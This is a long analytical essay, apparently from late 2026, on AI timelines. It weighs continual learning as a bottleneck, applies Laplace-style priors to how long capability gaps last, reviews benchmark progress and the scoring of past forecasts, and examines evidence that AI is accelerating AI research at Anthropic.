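Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, sees a difference in kind. His example of real learning is AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. It had one procedure for choosing moves and another that permanently changed its weights to make later moves better. It played better the longer it ran, without any expert games to copy.

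Byrnes imagines training a language-model-style network to imitate a game-playing system while that system learns, and then freezing the imitator's weights. The imitator could reproduce the play it had seen, but it would have to work out, with fixed weights, the effect of millions of further changes to the original's weights to keep improving as the original would. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do that is to run the learning algorithm itself.

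Byrnes makes a similar argument against relying on notes. He imagines an experiment, which nobody has run, where developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training material and then put several linear algebra textbooks into its input. A student would need weeks with the same books, and each chapter would change how she understood the next. The model's weights would stay the same as it read, and it could do only a limited number of processing steps before producing each word. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to answer difficult questions or extend the subject, and that it would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks.

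One critic replied that the model could write its own explanation of a matrix, suited to how it processes text, and then build on it for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that helped. The critic also doubted that automating AI research would require learning on this scale, because training already gives models knowledge of the relevant fields.

Byrnes's argument concerns only imitation and context, and he does not say that language models can never become superintelligent. He leaves open whether developers could build a continual learner by adding a program that keeps retraining a model, though he doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts and train themselves on them. His argument is strongest for a milestone such as founding a new science. It gives less support to Patel's example of a video editor, because the employer's preferences may be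 subtle but mostly combine ideas the model already knows.

### When other abilities are missing too

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, questioned whether solving continual learning would bring AGI any sooner. In his view, training on general text gives models broad but fairly shallow abilities, while reinforcement learning makes them extremely good at the particular skills companies have built exercises for. He thinks AGI in the next few years would require something as strong as reinforcement learning and as broad as general training. A model that could learn how a particular office works would be more useful, but it might still lack that combination. Someone who did not already expect AGI between 2026 and 2028 would therefore have little reason to expect it just because continual learning had been solved.

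Nesov made an exception for models that could apply reinforcement learning to themselves whenever they needed a new skill. He also thought continual learning might affect later dates indirectly, by increasing the use of AI enough to secure funding for the much larger training systems of 2028 to 2030.

In a small 2026 LessWrong survey of AI safety researchers, five of seven respondents gave less than a 50 percent chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30 percent. But four of six gave more than a 50 percent chance that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. The survey defined transformative AI systems as those able to do, without supervision, tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.

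The second result sets an upper limit on the probability each respondent could consistently give to transformative AI requiring continual learning. If the first transformative systems need the ability, they will have it, so the probability that they need it cannot exceed the probability that they have it. It could be lower, because the systems might have the ability without needing it. The other two respondents therefore could not consistently put the probability that it is required above 50 percent.

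With so few people, the majorities mean little, and the answers to each question ranged over 70 percentage points. The answers also depended on the wording. One respondent gave 40 percent for widespread use but would have given about 65 percent for working prototypes that were too expensive, unreliable or insecure for general use. According to two comments, the survey's definition of continual learning seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude an agent that writes skill files for itself.

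### The prediction for 2026

Enough of 2026 has passed to check Douglas's prediction that a satisfying solution would come that year, while Amodei's more general optimism had no date. By early December, agents with memory files were ordinary products and at least one company was retraining a model several times a day, but there was little sign of an AI that learned a job as a person does. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from October, says current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

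*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark published the same month, tests such improvement in 120 realistic jobs written by more than 50 professionals. Each job has five linked assignments, and agents must pass each one to reach the next. In one job, an engineer responsible for an old chip design lists the relevant bug fixes, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check security and write a notice for customers. The agents can keep notes and skills, but their weights stay fixed.

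Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments and completing all five in 23.3 percent of the jobs. These figures understate its performance, because every assignment it never reached counted as a failure. They imply that it passed about three-quarters of the assignments it did reach. Passing was also hard, because a submission had to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items.

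In those results, agents could resubmit failed work after getting feedback on the kind of mistake they had made. Across 17 combinations of models and software, this raised the median completion rate by only 5.3 percentage points, and a second try might have helped a little even without learning. An agent can also fail a chip-design assignment because it is bad at chip design, so the *Continual Learning Exam* scores do not measure learning alone. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which may do better.

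Douglas did not define "satisfying". By the standard of Patel's 2032 bet on human-like learning, Douglas's prediction has almost certainly failed. If he meant agents that carry useful lessons from one task to the next, it was at least partly right. Mowshowitz's prediction is also hard to call a success, because he expected it to be clear by now that files and context were enough, and people still disagree. The likely failure is a reason to think human-like learning is less likely in the next year or so, but it is weak evidence about whether AI needs such learning to automate research.

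### Testing a claimed bottleneck

Someone who calls an ability a bottleneck can make the claim testable by naming the milestone, the best workaround and a result that would show that the workaround fails. The table lists these for continual learning at three milestones and for computer use in Patel's tax bet.

| Milestone | Missing ability | Best workaround | Result that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
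| Superhuman AI Researcher | Continual learning | Agents share notes, code and experiment records, and the company retrains them often | Year-long projects stall unless people who know their history step in |
| AI that does all white-collar work | Continual learning | Each employer has its own files and LoRA | After six months of the same feedback, employers still prefer a person hired on the same day, by a growing margin |
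| Transformative AI | Continual learning | Firms reorganise work into short, well-documented jobs | Firms that do this for several years produce little more than firms that do not |
| A small business's taxes from start to finish | Reliable computer use | Software connects directly to banks, shops and the tax authority | The agent often fails because a record is available only on a website it cannot operate |

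The result has to concern the milestone, so a memory test alone would not be enough. The workaround also needs a serious trial, because the failure of a few hastily written notes is weak evidence against it. Setting a limit on cost and human help beforehand is useful, since almost any agent can look capable if enough people prepare its work.

If the workaround fails, researchers have to find out why. Suppose an AI video editor that keeps its own notes is still disappointing after six months. Researchers could give a fresh copy notes written by an experienced human editor. If that copy did well, the first one had probably failed to notice or record the right lessons, and better self-checking might be enough. If it did badly, they could fine-tune another copy on the six months of edits. An improvement would suggest that the job requires changes to the weights, as Patel believes. If every copy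 failed, the missing ability might be something else, such as judging which moments are funny, and solving continual learning might not bring the milestone any closer.

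## How long named gaps have lasted

If a milestone requires a missing ability, the delay depends on how long researchers take to develop it. It is hard to judge how difficult an undiscovered method will be to find, so forecasters look at how long people have already been trying and how long comparable gaps lasted.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before seeing any days, every value of that chance is equally plausible. Under these assumptions, the probability of a sunrise tomorrow is the fraction of past days with a sunrise, calculated after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises, the probability of a fourth is 4 out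 of 5.

The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. After n years without success, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). When these chances are multiplied together for m years in a row, most of the terms cancel. The chance of success within m more years is:

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The chance reaches 50 percent after n + 1 more years, which is about as long as the wait so far. The hazard rate falls with each failure because each failure suggests that the problem is hard.

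For continual learning, the result depends on when the count begins. Companies have sold large language models for roughly five years. If only those years count, the chance of a solution within the next six is 6 ÷ 12, or 50 percent, which happens to match Patel's estimate for the end of 2032. But researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a small network lost one set of addition facts while learning another. If all 37 years since then count, the chance is 6 ÷ 44, or 14 percent.

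Neither date is clearly right. The failures of the 1990s are weak evidence about the next six years, because almost nobody then was trying to build an AI that could learn an office job, and the networks were tiny. They are still some evidence, because later networks forget in much the same way.

### Allowing for hard problems

Tom Davidson found the same sensitivity when he applied the rule to AGI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he counted 64 years of failure from 1956, the usual start date for AI research, and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Starting the count in 2000 gave 43 percent, and starting it in 1800 gave 7 percent.

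Davidson thought all these figures were too high, because Laplace's rule starts with a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of trying. It also gives a 91 percent chance of success within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, rising to 99 percent if each month counts as a separate attempt.

His solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, based on the record of similar projects. If that chance is 1 in N and the forecaster otherwise follows Laplace, then after n years without success, the chance of success within m more years is m ÷ (N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson called the result a semi-informative prior, a starting estimate that uses some general knowledge but nothing about how close researchers seem to be.

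The table applies his formula to continual learning. The first-year chances are illustrative, and each result is the chance of a solution within six years.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting 5 years of trying | Counting 37 years of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 14% |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 4% |

The start date matters much less once the forecaster assumes the problem was hard to begin with. The forecaster then has the difficult task of choosing the chance of success in the first year. For AGI, Davidson preferred a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. One of his comparisons was a list of 11 ambitious scientific and technological goals, which took a median of 75 years to reach. Continual learning is a narrower goal than AGI, so a higher chance seems reasonable. A first-year chance of 1 in 20 implies even odds of success within the first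 19 years.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1989. When Davidson measured effort by researchers' time or by computing power, his estimates rose by a factor of two to four. After weighting several versions, he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8 percent, though plausible assumptions gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong summary of the method, objected that research has no clear "first trial" and that giving one a probability is useless. Davidson defended the method by arguing that the trials need not be real, as long as the resulting spread of possible waiting times is sensible. A more serious weakness, which he acknowledged, is that the method ignores evidence about how close AI systems are to the goal and how fast they are approaching it. Much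 of that evidence has appeared since 2021.

### Gaps that closed quickly

Some of the fastest progress has been on the ARC-AGI tests, whose designers look for tasks that people can manage but AI systems cannot. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a rule that turns one pattern of coloured squares into another, and must apply the rule to a new pattern. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent in May 2025, according to François Chollet and colleagues' paper on the test. Eighteen months later, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

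Much smaller systems also improved. In the ARC Prize Foundation's yearly competition, programs must work offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026 (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and learn how the game works, so the test involves learning during use, although over a much shorter period than a job does. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent, which Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

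On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models. This software preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and it raised the score to 99.9 percent. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the gain of about 37 percentage points came from better memory within a game. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in attributing the result to this software, since the model had already scored far more on the standard setup than any model had in March.

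An entry in the 2026 competition used a similar workaround. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files as they played. They scored 76 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one graphics card, with no training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training, none of them decisive. A forecaster waiting for a single breakthrough in learning from experience would not have found one in this entry.

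AI progress in mathematics moved from competition problems to famous open ones in little more than a year. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Models then improved on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems with known answers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026.

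That September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations that describe fluids. In the model's proof, a smoothly varying force makes a solution break down in finite time. The problem may already have been within reach, since the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent a year on it with help from Claude and Codex, according to anaguma's *Shortform* (2024) on LessWrong. Todd wrote in October that AI "seems to have" solved the problem, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

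Few people expected this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. If the yearly chance were constant, that median would imply about a 4 percent chance of success in the following 21 months. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by December 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight, much like the gap Ord described. For well-posed problems, this gap either closed within months or had never been much of an obstacle.

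### Gaps that stayed open

Progress on ordinary professional work has been slower. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to find the relevant background themselves and use the same tools as the staff. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February, AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

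In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 percent. The following month, Hong tested six models, including newer versions of both, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

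The zero partly reflects the strict standard. If an employee's work has to satisfy ten requirements, a model that improves from meeting five to meeting nine still fails. Passes could then follow quickly, or the last requirement could prove much harder than the others. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These are mostly failures of judgement, which might persist even in a model that remembered every previous project.

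Computer use is improving, but it is harder to say how much of the gap remains. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026), Pawel Jozefiak, a blogger who runs his own AI agent, wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "a generation ahead" at using his computer. That is one user's impression, and no published test has yet settled Patel's tax bet.

The lack of continual learning may be holding back robotics as well as office work. Patel argued in December 2025 that robot hardware was good enough, since a person with very little training can do useful work by operating a robot remotely. He thought a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Without one, developers had to gather data in a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. If he is right, robotics and continual learning are partly the same gap, and a forecaster should not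 add a separate delay for each.

### Why easily scored gaps close first

The gaps that closed quickly involved tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a puzzle, winning a game or writing a formal proof. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning on millions of attempts. A research plan is harder to check, because an expert has to read it and may not know for months whether it was any good.

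Researchers prefer tests that a computer can mark, so a history of AI progress based on benchmarks contains few gaps that are hard to score. ARC Prize aims to measure what AI still lacks compared with people, and it makes harder tests as the models improve. Each new test therefore starts with low scores by design, and a steep rise afterwards is less surprising than it looks.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can mislead a forecaster. Suppose half of all gaps are easy to score and have a 60 percent chance of closing each year, while the rest are hard to score and have a 10 percent chance. After two years, about half of the gaps have closed, which suggests a 30 percent chance of closing each year. But 82 percent of the closed gaps were easy to score, and most of those still open are hard to score. The remaining gaps have an average chance of only 18 percent of closing in the next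 year, and a gap known to be hard to score still has a 10 percent chance.

Continual learning falls between the two kinds. A company can measure whether an agent makes fewer mistakes on its fifth assignment than on its first, and the *Continual Learning Exam* measures something similar. How well a video editor understands one employer's taste is much harder to score. Short, checkable forms of learning on the job will therefore probably arrive well before the form that Patel's 2032 bet requires.

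Models can also score highly on a benchmark while the ability it was meant to measure is still weak. Hong and colleagues compare training a model for a particular benchmark with teaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Even without such training, a model may need only part of the ability a test is meant to measure in order to pass it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called Astra's ARC-AGI result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected Astra to work best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Epoch's November results fit that expectation. Users still complained after the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score two months later, according to TecStudio's Brazilian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

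Patel's December 2025 essay describes a longer version of the same pattern. He recalled that people had once thought general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning would each be enough for AGI. Models acquired all three to a considerable degree, yet they could not automate 95 percent of knowledge work. He wrote that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of such work.

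In his examples, three bottlenecks closed that had each been thought to be the last, and none of them was. Laplace's rule would give the next candidate a 1 in 5 chance of being the last, but three cases are too few to take that figure seriously, and the rule doesn't account for fewer gaps remaining as others close. Still, forecasters should expect many named gaps to close sooner than they look likely to, and should be slower to conclude that the milestone will follow.

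### Scoring the forecasters

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He used the rough figures from his March 2025 article and the formal forecasts he and others made for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He also considered company leaders' public statements and *AI 2027*. He checked whether each outcome was above or below the central forecast and, for his own forecasts, whether it fell within the range he gave.

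| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%; most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%; average well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Todd: 6 hours; most others: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
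| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Two of his own five panel forecasts missed because they underestimated the pace of progress, while his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

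He traced his errors to two assumptions. He had expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to its earlier rate, and it did not. He had also read low benchmark scores as if scores rose by equal amounts over time. A rise from 2 to 4 percent may take about as long as one from 10 to 20, because both are doublings, so a score of 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to how long the test would last.

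These results justify some suspicion of forecasts that treat a gap as obviously years from closing. But the five tests are not independent, because the same few generations of models produced every outcome, so one unexpectedly good year for AI could account for most of the errors. The largest errors were also in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to score. Forecasts of AI's use at work were much closer, and Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on employment or GDP by this point.

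Revenue complicates that distinction, because customers pay for useful work. In December 2025 Patel thought models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists had predicted, but useful only as fast as sceptics had predicted. He expected revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. Usefulness therefore grew faster than he expected, even though no model matched Epoch's staff in Epoch's tests.

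### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Some sceptics think that AGI cannot come from language models and will require a new paradigm, a change as fundamental as the Transformer or deep learning. They often conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, grants the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion.

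Alexander asks how large a change AGI would need. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the Transformer to 2017, and uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for another advance of each size. Under this law, something that has lasted n years will probably last about n more. The next advance as large as the Transformer should therefore take about nine years, and the next as large as deep learning about 16. The chance of an advance within m years is m ÷ (n + m), which is Laplace's rule without the extra 1. This chance reaches 25 percent after three years for an advance as large as the Transformer, and after a little over five for one as large as deep learning. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs such a change should put the chance of getting it within three to five years at 25 percent.

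Alexander's own list of advances provides a rough check on the rule. It dates the multi-layer perceptron, a forerunner of today's networks, to 1967. Applied in 1976, the rule would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1985, but deep learning took until 2010. Applied in 1990, it would have given 2013, which was nearly right. The rule can work reasonably well over many cases and still be wrong by decades in the particular case being forecast.

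The rule also has the fault that Davidson found in Laplace's rule, which is that it makes early success too likely. If a typical advance of this size had only a 1 in 20 chance of arriving in its first year, the chance of an advance comparable to the Transformer within three years would be about 10 percent, and the chance of one comparable to deep learning within five years would be about 13 percent. The next major advance also might not be the one that AGI needs. A forecaster who gives it an even chance of being the right one would halve these figures.

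Alexander considers two other objections. The first is that researchers may have found the easiest ideas already. He replies that the number of researchers has grown extremely fast, which should at least compensate. This agrees with Davidson's estimates, which were higher when he counted researchers' time instead of years. The second is that a new method takes time to become useful, as five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of those years building larger computer systems, which they could now use for a new method almost at once.

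A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, a LessWrong post by Steven Byrnes, argued more cautiously from computing costs. The commenter estimated that as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years, when researchers could afford many experiments at that scale. The commenter still thought that this and the growth in research justified no more than about a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years, before allowing for any help from language models, whereas Alexander's forecast reaches 25 percent in less than half that time.

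His last argument is that companies have little reason to adopt a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the ideas they already have, before progress resumes from the same level. This is the weakest part of the essay. Companies are already working on continual learning without waiting for other progress to stop, and they have not found a satisfying method. Byrnes also thinks that for AI modelled on the brain, most of the work is making it relevant at all. Such AI could perform far worse than language models for years and then quickly overtake them.

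Alexander's main point still holds after these corrections, because even a 5 or 10 percent chance of the necessary discovery within three years is too high to dismiss AGI as a distant problem. But someone who puts AGI at 50 percent by 2030 should lower that figure substantially if they become convinced that AGI needs a discovery on the scale of the Transformer.

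## When AI speeds up the research that closes the gap

Laplace's rule and Lindy's law estimate how much longer a problem will take to solve from how long people have already worked on it, which works only if research continues at about the same pace. In his June 2025 reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo expected the pace to increase as AI automated coding and research, so that a solution to continual learning that would otherwise take until 2032 would arrive in about 2028.

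A research-year is the progress researchers would make in a year at the mid-2025 pace. A gap that would close in mid-2032 at that pace was seven research-years away in mid-2025. If the pace stays the same until the end of 2026, researchers will have completed one and a half research-years and have five and a half left.

Suppose AI then raises the pace to 1.7 times normal, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic in November 2026. If the pace stays there, the remaining work takes 5.5 ÷ 1.7, or about 3.2 years, and the gap closes in March 2030. If the pace also doubles every year, the number of research-years completed t years after the start of 2027 is:

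1.7 × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

ln 2 is about 0.69. The total reaches 5.5 after about 1.7 years, in September 2028. By then, research is 5.5 times as fast as in 2025.

The gap may take more or less than seven research-years to close. Patel's even bet on 2032 implied about a 9 percent chance of a solution each year. The last column of the table applies that chance to each research-year instead of each calendar year, and assumes that nobody has found a solution by the end of 2026.

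| Pace from January 2027 | A gap of 7 research-years closes | A gap of 14 research-years closes | Chance of a solution by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mid-2032 | Mid-2039 | 17% |
| 1.7 times normal | March 2030 | May 2034 | 27% |
| 1.7 times normal, doubling every year | September 2028 | August 2029 | 50% |

Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028, as the doubling pace implies. He and Patel could therefore have agreed on how hard the problem was and disagreed only on how fast people and machines would work on it.

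If the pace keeps doubling, a problem twice as hard takes only 11 months longer to solve. If the pace stays at 1.7, it takes about four years longer. A forecast that assumes rapid acceleration therefore depends much less on how hard continual learning is than on whether the acceleration continues.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The best outside evidence about the current pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment for it. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

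The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

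The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR also had evidence that it could not publish. Most of its team concluded that, where tasks were clearly specified, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. If the pace stayed constant from January 2027, the seven-research-year gap would close in the spring of 2031 at a factor of 1.3, in October 2029 at a factor of 2, and in the autumn of 2028 at a factor of 3.

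The cause of the speed-up matters mainly because it affects what happens next. A company that has hired more people or discovered a better training method may go faster for a while without accelerating further. If AI is doing the work, each better model may raise the pace again. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7.

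Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average.

The 80 percent guess is also the hardest part of the assessment for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

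*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation that uses only public data. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued there that Anthropic was repeating what had happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning also caused that later change, each company sped up once and neither has begun to speed up continuously.

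METR's guess can also be right only if the gain from the new training method faded during 2026 while AI's help grew enough to replace it. That could easily have happened, since the early gains from a new method do run out. But a public graph would look much the same whether or not it happened, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that might settle the question, so the constant pace in the table deserves substantial weight.

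### How much faster researchers must be working

Doubling AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of the same power. If the two had contributed equally and AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress has to become three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as computing power, it has to become two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three times.

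Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires more labour each month. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

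This estimate is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Employees voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose. Cotra stresses that the estimate is also very uncertain. A tenfold speed-up would be more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than having ten times the staff, because ten people on one project get in each other's way.

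### Why the AI Futures Project was surprised

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder, which brought his forecast date forward by about six months. The later forecasts concern three different milestones.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland |
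| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 50 percent before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely during 2027, according to all of the forecasters |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

Automating research is harder than automating coding, so Lifland's August date for an SAR was almost certainly no earlier than his date for an Automated Coder. His SAR forecast therefore moved by at least two years in under three months, while Kokotajlo's moved by one or two years.

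Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason. A 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though real progress had lagged behind that scenario in 2025. Under the team's most aggressive model, the chance of this acceleration had been below 4 percent.

Cotra's arithmetic suggests why the chance was so small. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, with the gain doubling every five months. That implies coding would be about 2.5 times as fast by mid-November. If the same speed-up applied to all research work, the square-root rule would make algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast. Averaging that with an unchanged contribution from training compute makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, researchers would have to work nearly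 six times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

The project's model is more elaborate, but it has the same gap between labour and overall progress. Other forecasters expected similar figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result than by how many people it surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

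Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model's inputs or structure were wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. Meanwhile, they continued to use the model but kept only the simulations that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for an SAR in those simulations was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, because most simulations that reached 1.7 had been accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

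This procedure is fragile because it relies on a small and unusual fraction of the simulations, and choosing runs that match one observation does not fix a model whose structure is wrong. The project's simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent growth in models' research taste (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028.

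The simpler methods rely heavily on Anthropic's own data, although they do not all depend on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's staff misjudge how much AI helps them, the error would affect several of these methods at once.

All these dates assume that companies do not deliberately slow down, but a slowdown is a real possibility. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, while METR was carrying out the assessment, Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow its work on capabilities.

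### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He dropped his December 2025 objection to automated researchers, and by November 2026 he thought AI as good as the best human researchers at AI research was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected such systems to produce superintelligence soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

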